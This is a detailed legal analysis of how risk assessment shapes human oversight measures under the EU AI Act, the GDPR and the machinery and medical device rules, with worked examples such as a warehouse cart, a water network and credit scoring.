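# How risk assessment determines the choice of human oversight measures under EU product and AI regulation

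## How EU product law leaves design choices to the manufacturer

EU product safety law sets goals and leaves most of the engineering to the manufacturer. The laws on machinery, toys or medical devices describe results, such as moving parts that cannot injure the user. The manufacturer uses its own risk assessment to decide which guards, limits, warnings or instructions will achieve those results.

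In 2024 the EU extended this method to artificial intelligence with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act's main design requirements apply to AI systems classed as high-risk because of their use (sorting job applications, for example) or their safety role in a regulated product. One of those requirements is human oversight, meaning arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, override or stop a system in use. The provider largely decides whether that person must approve each output, watch the system run or check its results afterwards, and how to balance human oversight with limits built into the design.

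### From a legal goal to the CE marking

Most EU product laws follow a template called the New Legislative Framework. The AI Act does too, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft quality management standard from CEN, a European standards body. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* contrasts this approach with that of the EU's other digital laws, such as the GDPR on data protection and the Digital Services Act on online platforms.

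The law sets essential requirements, which describe in general terms the results a product must achieve. For high-risk AI they concern risk management, data quality, logging, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The manufacturer then identifies the ways its product could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, chooses measures, tests them and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It records this work in technical documentation and puts the product through a conformity assessment, which it carries out alone or, for some products, with a notified body (an independent organisation designated to assess products before sale). Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which is its own statement that the product meets EU law. Unlike new medicines, most products reach the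 market without an authority approving their design.

An AI system must comply from the moment the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Placing it on the market means supplying it commercially for distribution or use in the EU, whether for money or free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, which according to CEN includes the provider's own use. A hospital that builds a triage tool for its own wards can therefore be a provider without selling anything.

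### What following a standard gives the manufacturer

Essential requirements are too general to build a product from, so the Commission asks the European standards bodies to turn them into technical specifications. A European standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard. Using it is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers. An annex to the standard maps those requirements to its clauses. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that thinks the product is unlawful has to disprove conformity. A company that doesn't follow the standard can still comply, but it has to show conformity without the presumption.

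In its 2024 paper *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, expected standards to specify how a provider selects, implements and tests oversight measures, with outcomes that others can verify. The measures themselves would depend on the intended use and risks of the particular system. The Centre doubted that standards could prescribe an oversight arrangement for each type of system, which would take back the freedom that the law gives.

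The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), does not specify an acceptable level of risk, although providers have to set objective criteria for what is acceptable. Two providers of similar systems could both follow the draft and end up with different amounts of human involvement, provided each can justify its criteria and show that its measures work.

Even a ban can let the provider choose how to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act to add a ban concerning AI-generated intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems with other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals, the explanatory text that precedes the articles, list refusal training,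 content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards. The provider chooses among them, and its choice is adequate if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents the outcome or makes it sufficiently unlikely.

### The terms on which the choice depends

The manufacturer of a self-driving cart that moves pallets around a warehouse is the company that places it on the market under its own name. Under the AI Act, a company that does the same with an AI system is the provider. The warehouse operator, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer.

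The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Workers riding on the cart would be an example, whether or not they know they are breaking the rules.

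Stating the intended purpose is already a design choice. A cart intended for "moving pallets in aisles closed to pedestrians" will meet fewer people than one intended for "moving pallets", so it calls for different measures. The statement can also affect whether an AI system counts as high-risk. Under the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, a system has a safety function if the intended purpose its provider gives it is to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property. Being part of a regulated product is not enough, and systems solely for convenience or better performance have no safety function. However, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that such systems stay out of the high-risk category only if their failure creates no health or safety risk.

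Risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Counting incidents alone would hide the difference in risk between a cart that often brushes against shelving and one that very rarely crushes a foot. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. Harm here means harm to people. CEN-CENELEC include fundamental rights along with health and safety, and exclude risks to the organisation itself. The relevant harm therefore includes wrongly rejecting a job applicant but not the employer's legal bills.

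### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

People use "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement that involves a person. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define such terms by cause and effect, and in practice their test is what happens if the person does nothing.

When a human is in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. A car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, for example, stays in its lane until the driver confirms. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting for approval, but a person can overrule it, as a driver can when the same car chooses a route around a traffic jam. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. Later review takes place after the output has taken effect, so it can improve only future outputs, as when a shop owner reads the week's chatbot answers on Friday and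 corrects the settings.

A system that waits for approval has a human in the loop, while one that proceeds unless someone vetoes the decision within ten seconds has a human on the loop, though their screens can look alike. A delay alone does not turn a check into later review. If a clerk checks the day's decisions in the evening and the letters go out the next morning, the clerk can still stop every one of them.

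Some functions don't allow a person to intervene while they are acting. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct, though a person can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. In such cases, protection has to come mostly from measures other than live supervision.

### Four kinds of measure

Technical measures are part of the product, like a speed limit in the cart's software. Organisational measures concern the people and routines around it, such as staffing levels and training. Deployment measures restrict where, when and for whom the system operates. Human oversight puts a person in a position to override the system. A manufacturer can build in the speed limit, but it depends on the deployer to provide the staff, and usually to keep the system to the places and hours in the instructions.

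These measures can partly replace one another. Suppose the cart travels at 2 metres per second and a supervisor at a screen needs 1.5 seconds to notice a person in its path and press stop. The cart covers 3 metres before it begins to brake. If its speed is limited to 0.5 metres per second, it covers only 0.75 metres, and a slower or less attentive supervisor may be good enough. If the cart runs only at night in a locked hall, a supervisor may have little left to do.

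The measures are only partial substitutes, because each fails in a different way. A slow cart can still pin someone against a wall, the locked hall doesn't protect a cleaner who comes in with a key, and temporary staff may have missed the training. The measures also have different drawbacks. At a quarter of the speed, the cart moves far fewer pallets, while a supervisor must be paid for every shift. In practice, choosing an oversight measure consists mainly of comparing options like these.

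### The timetable as of December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for systems in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved both dates. The European Parliament and Council said compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements.

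| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act in force |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus in force |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 applies |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, for example in employment, education or law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

Machinery has a separate row because the Omnibus also removed it from the AI Act's direct regime. The Medical Device Regulation already applies, so a manufacturer of AI-based diagnostic software must manage the software's risks now, regardless of the date in the last row.

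### Which standards exist

Medical device manufacturers can already use a list of cited harmonised standards, which the Commission last extended in June 2026, according to NSF's *EU Updates Harmonised Standards Under the MDR* (2026). The AI Act has one cited harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality management system under Article 17. CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that took on the Commission's request, announced it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation.

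The rest are drafts, which carry the prefix "prEN". The table combines the July 2026 list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities, with later notices from DIN, the German standards body.

| Subject | Standard | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Final, with presumption of conformity since October 2026 |
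| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft; German comment period ended 11 November 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft; German comment period ended 7 October 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft; at the public comment stage since May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft; at the public comment stage since May 2026 |
| Bias, and data quality | prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Drafts |
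| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The draft standards on risk management and on human oversight matter most for choosing an oversight measure. A provider that follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its risk assessment is sound or that its overseers can do their job.

The contents of the standards are also still changing. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) shows that in February 2026 a single draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency. By July human oversight had its own draft. Confidentiality rules cover all ongoing projects, according to the newsletter, but outsiders can buy drafts at the comment stage. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the human oversight draft, costs from €105.20. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked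 the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). That date will be hard to meet for the risk management standard, because the German comment period on DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) closed only on 11 November. EN 18286 is a rough guide to the pace. Its public comment stage ended in late January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. It was adopted in July and cited in October, about eight and a half months after comments closed. At that pace, the risk management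 and human oversight standards would reach the Official Journal in the summer of 2027, a few months before the first high-risk duties begin. Until then, providers have to base their choice of oversight measures on the legal text and on drafts that can still change.

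## What the AI Act requires on human oversight and what it leaves open

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the human oversight rules for how providers design and deliver their systems, while deployers' own duties are in Article 26. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not change the text of Article 14 or Article 9 (on risk management), but it changed which systems they apply to.

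### Fixed and open parts of Article 14

| Paragraph | Fixed | Open |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use | What counts as effective |
| 14(2) | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse | How much of this work falls to oversight and how much to other measures |
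| 14(3) | The provider must identify the oversight measures before the system reaches the market or enters service | Which measures, and whether they sit in the product, with the deployer or both |
| 14(4) | The system must reach the deployer in a form that gives overseers certain abilities | How far each ability goes in a particular system |
| 14(5) | Two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it | Whether EU or national law makes an exception for police, migration, border or asylum uses |

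Article 14 sets no test for effectiveness, such as a maximum reaction time or a limit on the number of cases per reviewer. The provider has to work out such figures for its own system.

Article 14(3) of the AI Act ties human oversight to risk assessment by requiring measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". These factors can call for different levels of oversight, and the Act has no formula for weighing them against each other. Software that ranks job applicants has little autonomy if a recruiter makes every choice, yet the risk to applicants is considerable if the recruiter opens only the top ten files. Software that controls pressure in a water network may act thousands of times a day without human involvement, while mechanical valves keep the possible harm small.

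Paragraph 3 also lets the provider build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Alone, it would allow a provider to leave everything to the deployer, but Article 9(5) puts design measures first. The provider must also identify the deployer's measures in advance. An instruction that "the customer shall ensure adequate supervision" would hardly be enough, because it leaves the customer to work out the measure.

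Under paragraph 4, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and monitor it for anomalies. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output) and interpret the output correctly. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all. They must also be able to intervene or stop the system in a safe state, one in which it causes no unacceptable risk.

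The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". For software that grades exams, a stop button adds little because a wrong grade does its damage after the program has finished. The power to reverse the grade matters far more. For software that runs pumps in a water network, reversing a command may come too late, and the stop function needs careful design because an abrupt halt could cut off a hospital's supply. The wording doesn't settle whether a provider may leave out an ability altogether. A provider that does so should at least be able to show that the ability would not have reduced any risk in that system.

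Paragraph 5 sets a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a station with a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) limits the burden by allowing the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It can also be enough for the system's logs to record their checks automatically.

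The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. A provider can't grant itself the exception. The exception removes only the two-person check, so the other four paragraphs still apply. Even so, it could cover much of the use of these systems, since police and border authorities are obvious users.

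### Why Article 14 does not put a person in every decision

Paragraph 5 is the only part of Article 14 that requires a human to approve an output before it can be acted on. The legislature evidently knew how to write such a requirement but did so for only one type of system. The other paragraphs concern monitoring, overriding and interrupting the system, which a person can do while it otherwise runs by itself.

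Baum and Laux treat oversight under Article 14 as corrective. They hold that the overseer must be prepared and able to intervene, not merely placed where intervention is theoretically possible. An overseer who watches attentively and rightly leaves the system alone is still providing oversight, because they would have corrected a bad output. Bauer (2026) similarly concludes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that the law requires a person to be able to override the system but doesn't require a person to be present.

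More human involvement does not always improve compliance. A clerk who must approve 400 benefit recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks, and perhaps no time to open the file. The clerk takes part in every decision but has little chance of noticing a wrong one. An engineer who supervises twenty pumps and intervenes only when an alarm sounds may satisfy Article 14 more easily, if the alarms are reliable and leave enough time to act.

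Effective human oversight is difficult to prove. Bauer points out that an authority can see whether a company assigned and trained someone to oversee an AI system, but that this is a poor guide to whether the person could overturn an output.

### When data protection law requires a person

Article 22 of the GDPR sets a stricter limit for some decisions about people. It gives individuals a right not to face decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The AI Act doesn't displace this right, because one of its clauses leaves the GDPR unaffected.

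The only exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

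According to Baum and Laux, lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, which makes it a different kind of rule from Article 14 of the AI Act. A person who could have intervened but let the decision through without seeing it may be enough for Article 14, but probably does not keep the decision from being solely automated under Article 22.

The Court of Justice made the limit harder to avoid in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (Case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the score to lenders. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it only prepared the lender's decision. Having a loan officer who nearly always follows the score therefore doesn't take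 its calculation outside Article 22. As Baum and Laux observe, whether a score or recommendation legally counts as a decision is a separate question from where in the process a human is involved.

A provider of credit-scoring software could reasonably conclude that spot checks are commensurate with the risk under Article 14. Under the GDPR, its customers might still need a person who actually decides each case, unless one of the three exceptions applies. That duty falls on the organisation that controls the data processing, which is often the deployer. A provider that considers only the AI Act could therefore sell a system that complies with the Act but that its customers can't lawfully use as planned.

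In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate omnibus on data and digital law, to restate Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposed wording, such a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would give lenders and insurers more room to automate decisions, whatever their oversight arrangements under the AI Act.

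### Whether strong design measures can replace oversight

Suppose the water network's software can't raise the pressure above certain limits, because mechanical valves open at those limits regardless of its commands. The provider proposes that an engineer read the logs once a week. Whether this satisfies Article 14 depends on how much discretion the provider has.

On a strict reading of the AI Act, every high-risk system needs a person who can notice problems and intervene while the system is running. Under this reading, the risk assessment determines only the form of oversight, such as approval of each output or an alarm that calls someone to a screen. On a flexible reading, the risk assessment also determines how much oversight is needed, so strong enough design measures can reduce it to occasional review.

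The opening paragraph of Article 14 favours the strict reading, because it applies to all high-risk systems, with no exemption for those whose remaining risk is low. However, it requires oversight "during the period in which they are in use", which can mean each hour of operation or the system's service life as a whole. A weekly log review could meet the requirement under the second meaning but not the first.

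The best support for the flexible reading is Article 14(2), under which oversight should reduce risks "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has applied the Act's other requirements. This suggests that oversight deals mainly with the remaining risks, so if the valves leave very little risk, the engineer has little to do. But "in particular" adds emphasis rather than setting a condition. The legislature could have omitted those two words if it had wanted to require oversight only where risks persist.

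Article 9(4) also requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements work in combination, to minimise risks more effectively and strike an appropriate balance in the measures that fulfil them. A provider can cite this rule to justify spending more on valves and less on supervision. It is difficult to read the rule as a right to drop human oversight, however, because the balance concerns how to fulfil the requirements, and human oversight is one of them.

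Recital 73 can support either side. It calls for oversight measures to guarantee, where appropriate, "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The valves are such constraints, so the recital treats at least some design limits as part of oversight rather than an alternative to it. But the same sentence calls for a system that responds to its human operator and for overseers with the competence, training and authority to do their job, so the constraints supplement the human overseers. A recital can help interpret an article but can't remove the article's requirements.

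Paragraph 4 makes weekly review alone harder to defend. An overseer should be able to disregard an output "in any particular situation" and to stop the system. Someone who reads Monday's log on Friday is too late to do either for Monday's outputs. The provider may limit these abilities under the words "as appropriate and proportionate", but then has to explain why nobody needs them between reviews.

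There is also a practical argument for flexibility. Baum and Laux describe a form of human involvement in which people set limits in advance, inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. They suggest that this may remain workable for AI agents (systems that carry out series of actions by themselves) when the agents act too fast and in too many places for people to correct them live. By their definition, a limit that nobody can revisit during the system's life is only design. Their argument is a reason to value limits set in advance as protection, but it doesn't establish that limits alone satisfy Article 14, since Baum and Laux also hold that legal oversight requires a real capacity to intervene.

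The wording as a whole best fits a position between the two readings. Design measures can reduce how often a person checks the system, how many people the deployer needs and how quickly they must react, but they can't remove oversight entirely. Weekly review of the water network would be defensible if the remaining problems develop over weeks and someone can still stop the software at any time. If no one could stop it between reviews, the provider would be relying on the flexible reading alone.

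The dispute matters less for systems that judge people. A valve can limit pressure whatever the software does, but no comparable device can limit how many applicants a ranking tool treats unfairly. Some wrongful rejections will remain even if the provider improves the data and tests for bias. Such a system is therefore likely to meet the condition "where such risks persist" in the normal case, and it then needs substantial oversight under both readings.

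No court has ruled on the point, because Article 14 doesn't apply until December 2027. The Commission could take a non-binding position before then in the guidelines it has announced on complying with the high-risk requirements.

### A human reviewer does not lower the risk class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid Article 14 by adding a reviewer and arguing that the system only advises. This applies to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment or access to public benefits. The intended purpose determines the class, and human involvement alone doesn't change it. A tool for selecting job applicants, for example, has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter signs off on the result. Because the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, that oversight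 can't be the reason for taking a system out of the category.

According to Bauer's summary, the draft keeps a system in the high-risk class if the person added to review its output can't in fact overturn it. The Commission takes the stricter position that even a reviewer with the power to overturn every output doesn't change the system's intended purpose.

Human involvement can matter indirectly, through an exemption in Article 6(3). A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk class if it does only one of the following:

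- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a proper human review follows
- a preparatory task

The exemption never covers profiling, meaning automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. How people work with the system can help show that its task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. In the draft, software that files visa documents into fixed folders can qualify, but software that labels them "useful" or "less useful" can't, because it evaluates them.

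The Commission makes a similar distinction for tools that advise officials. A tool that gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may be preparatory, but one that recommends an outcome in the particular case plays a decisive role in the assessment, even though the officer formally decides. This is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA, where the score's influence also mattered more than who signed the refusal.

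For systems that look for deviations in past decisions, a "proper" human review under the draft has to be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to consider the elements of the original assessment along with the AI's result, so just clicking "confirm" is not enough. The system should also explain the discrepancy, since a flag alone would give the reviewer too little to work with.

CDT Europe, a digital rights group, objected that several examples in the draft wrongly suggest that human oversight can remove a system from the high-risk category, according to the CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. It also wanted more emphasis on automation bias. The draft's general rule is clear enough, but the worry has some basis because one of the exemption's conditions depends on human review, and the provider itself assesses whether its system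 meets that condition.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the consultation ran until 23 June, according to the law firm Gowling WLG (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Even a final version won't be binding, as the Commission notes, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Which AI in products falls under Article 14

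A different test, with two conditions, determines whether AI in regulated products is high-risk. The AI must be a product covered by one of the listed product laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. If either condition isn't met, Article 14 doesn't apply, and the product law alone determines how much human oversight the product needs.

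The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" by tying the safety function to the intended purpose. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for convenience or efficiency, but Article 6(1b) brings back those whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment doesn't count toward high-risk classification if the product needs one only because of risks other than those to health and safety, such as radio interference.

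The change is smaller than it looks, because the test based on failure remains. The European Commission had also interpreted the old definition in much the same way in its May draft, before the Omnibus took effect. The draft gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Efficiency isn't a safety function, but the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that an AI failure could lead to carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits isn't a safety component, because its failure would lead to a cold room or a higher bill.

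The definition still covers failures that endanger property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. It is therefore unclear whether the definition covers an efficiency system that could ruin a factory's equipment without endangering anyone.

The gas example also suggests that some manufacturers may be able to avoid the human oversight duty through product design. An independent mechanical cut-off could close the gas supply before an AI error becomes dangerous. If the cut-off is reliable enough, a failure of the AI may no longer endanger anyone, and the AI may stop being a safety component. Article 14 would then no longer apply, whether or not the flexible reading of it is correct. The Commission doesn't discuss this variation, but it follows from making the test depend on how the product is designed. A provider of recruitment software can't avoid the duty this way, because the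 software's classification depends on its purpose.

### Where product law may take over

The Omnibus also added Article 2(13), which concerns high-risk AI in products. It allows limits on the application of Articles 9 to 15 (including Article 14 on human oversight) and Articles 17 to 25 (including the provider's quality management duties) where product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. It applies only to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices, toys and lifts, so it excludes stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools.

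A manufacturer can't decide for itself that its product law is equivalent. The Commission must specify the systems, requirements, conditions and extent of each limitation in delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts under a power the law gives it. The limitation must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. This could be hard to achieve for human oversight, because Article 14 is also meant to protect fundamental rights, whereas product laws deal mainly with physical safety. A product law might match Article 14 on the risk of injury but not address a diagnostic system that performs worse for one ethnic group.

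The Commission must adopt these acts by 2 August 2027, a year before the high-risk duties for AI in products begin. It doesn't appear to have published a draft as of early December 2026. Until it adopts the acts, a manufacturer of AI-based medical devices has to plan to comply with all of Article 14, even though part of it may never apply to its products.

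## Machinery and medical devices: how oversight follows from the product's risk assessment

Under the EU's machinery and medical device laws, whether someone has to watch a self-driving cart or check the output of scan-reading software depends on the hazards the manufacturer finds and on some specific rules about autonomous machines and users' mistakes. Neither law has a general article on human oversight. For machinery, this will change when the Commission adds AI requirements, which must apply by August 2028. From that month, Article 14 of the AI Act will also apply to high-risk AI in medical devices.

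### When a machinery requirement applies

The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Most of its essential requirements, set out in Annex III, apply only if the corresponding hazard exists under the conditions of use the manufacturer foresees or in foreseeable abnormal situations.

A manufacturer can set a requirement aside only if its risk assessment finds no relevant hazard. If the hazard is small, the requirement still applies, though a modest measure may be enough. If the state of the art doesn't allow the manufacturer to reach an objective, the design must come as close to it as possible. The general principles for choosing measures, which put design changes first, apply in every case.

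If a machine is designed for varying levels of autonomy, the manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could later arise from the intended evolution of the machine's "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", as far as the manufacturer can foresee them at the time of sale. If the warehouse cart learns shorter routes during its first month, for example, the manufacturer has to consider the routes it could learn, including one that passes the door of the break room. The manufacturer also has to assess how several carts interact if they work together as one system. The recitals add that the assessment should cover software updates the manufacturer already plans.

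Annex III doesn't define "self-evolving", although several rules on control systems depend on the term's meaning. It could cover only machines that keep learning in use, or also a vision model that learned from images before sale and no longer changes. A recital about machinery that can "learn to perform new actions" fits the narrower meaning better.

### Limits on what a learning machine can do

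For all control systems, section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions as part of its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. If a cart's speed limit near people is 0.5 metres per second, the cart must not learn to exceed it, and a shift manager must not be able to raise it.

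Reasonably foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations, which limits how far a manufacturer can rely on supervision. If a tired supervisor could foreseeably restart a cart while someone is kneeling in front of it, the cart itself has to prevent the accident.

Three more rules apply to machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic that are designed for varying levels of autonomy:

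- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

The manufacturer decides the size of the machine's task and movement space. This decision, like the statement of the intended purpose, affects how much supervision the machine needs.

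The duty to keep the machine correctable comes closest to human oversight, but it doesn't specify that a person must make the correction or how quickly. A technician who can restore the cart's original route map whenever the learned routes prove unsafe would seem to satisfy it. The phrase "at all times" probably rules out a machine that only the factory can correct at its yearly service, but it doesn't clearly require someone who can overrule the cart as it turns into an aisle.

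Under the Machinery Regulation, the recorded data serve only to demonstrate conformity after a reasoned request from a national authority, so the rule gives an injured worker or a safety representative no right to see them. The same restriction applies to the log of interventions and new versions of safety software that all control systems must keep for five years after each upload.

### Rules on the people around the machine

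Manufacturers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible. One principle they must take into account is "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". A design that depends on someone watching twelve camera feeds for a whole shift would conflict with this principle, even if that person could stop any cart within a second. Another principle is to avoid a work rate set by the machine, which is a problem for designs that require a person to approve each item on a moving conveyor belt.

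The interface must also suit the foreseeable characteristics of the operators. Where relevant, a machine that learns and is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy must respond appropriately to people and tell operators what it will do and why. For example, the cart could project its next turn onto the floor. Someone standing in the aisle needs to know where the cart will be in two seconds, which is much narrower than understanding the system's capabilities and limits under Article 14.

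Some rules provide for machinery that runs unsupervised, which suggests that not every machine needs a human overseer. If a fault in unsupervised machinery could endanger people, the machine must have a sound or light signal to warn them. A machine in automatic mode may restart after a stoppage without human intervention, provided this creates no hazard.

Most machines need an emergency stop. The manufacturer can leave it out if it wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. Hand-held and hand-guided portable machines are exempt. The stop must be a backup to other safeguards, so it can't replace a guard.

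### Supervising autonomous mobile machinery

The nearest equivalent to Article 14 is a rule for autonomous mobile machinery, which includes the warehouse cart. Such machinery has a mode in which it ensures all its essential safety functions in its area without constant interaction with an operator. Where relevant, it must have a supervisory function, which the Regulation defines as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders.

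The supervisor must have a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. The machine must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require intervention. The supervisor can use the supervisory function only to stop or start the machine remotely, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

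This puts a human on the loop. The function stays on whenever the cart is moving, but the supervisor can do other work until an alert arrives. However, the cart can give alerts only about problems it detects. If its sensors miss a person lying on the floor, the supervisor may have no reason to look at the screen. The Regulation deals with such dangers mainly through the machine's design. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while the supervisor is giving orders. The cart must also run in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.

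Under the rule, the supervisory function may allow remote actions only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This makes sense for starting the cart, but read literally, it would also block a remote stop when the camera fails, which is when the supervisor may need it most. A cart that stops by itself when it loses the camera or the connection avoids this problem.

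It is also unclear when a supervisory function is "relevant". A manufacturer could argue that a cart in a fenced hall doesn't need one because nobody can get near it. But the ban on operating without an active supervisory function suggests that this kind of machine normally has one. A manufacturer that leaves it out should at least be able to list the situations in which a supervisor could have helped and explain why those situations don't arise.

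| Duty | What triggers it | Can the risk assessment dispense with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess hazards from later evolution | Intended self-evolving behaviour in a machine designed for varying autonomy | No, it is part of the assessment |
| Fix the limits of safety functions | A hazard from the control system | Only if there is no such hazard |
| Limit task and movement space; keep the machine correctable | Self-evolving behaviour in a machine designed for varying autonomy | Only if there is no corresponding hazard |
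| Record safety-related decisions | The same, with a software-based safety system | Only if there is no corresponding hazard |
| Reduce fatigue and stress; explain planned actions | Operators working with the machine; explanations only "where relevant" | It determines the measures, and whether explanations are relevant |
| Emergency stop | Machinery in general, except portable hand-held or hand-guided machines | Yes, if a stop wouldn't lessen the risk |
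| Supervisory function | Autonomous mobile machinery, "where relevant" | Possibly, but the text doesn't say when |

### The transfer of machinery out of the AI Act's direct regime

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws, alongside the product law. Very little of the Act applies directly to products under Section B laws, which include those on civil aviation, and the product rules have to incorporate the requirements. The Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, so Article 14 won't apply directly to AI in machinery.

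In return, the European Parliament and Council required the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's relevant design requirements, including Article 14, and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act, but the Commission doesn't have to copy Article 14 word for word and could instead build on the existing supervisory function.

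The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 26, under which deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation governs how manufacturers design machines and has little to do with how employers staff them. A warehouse operator would still have general duties under workplace safety law, but would not have the AI Act's specific duty to choose a suitable overseer for its cart.

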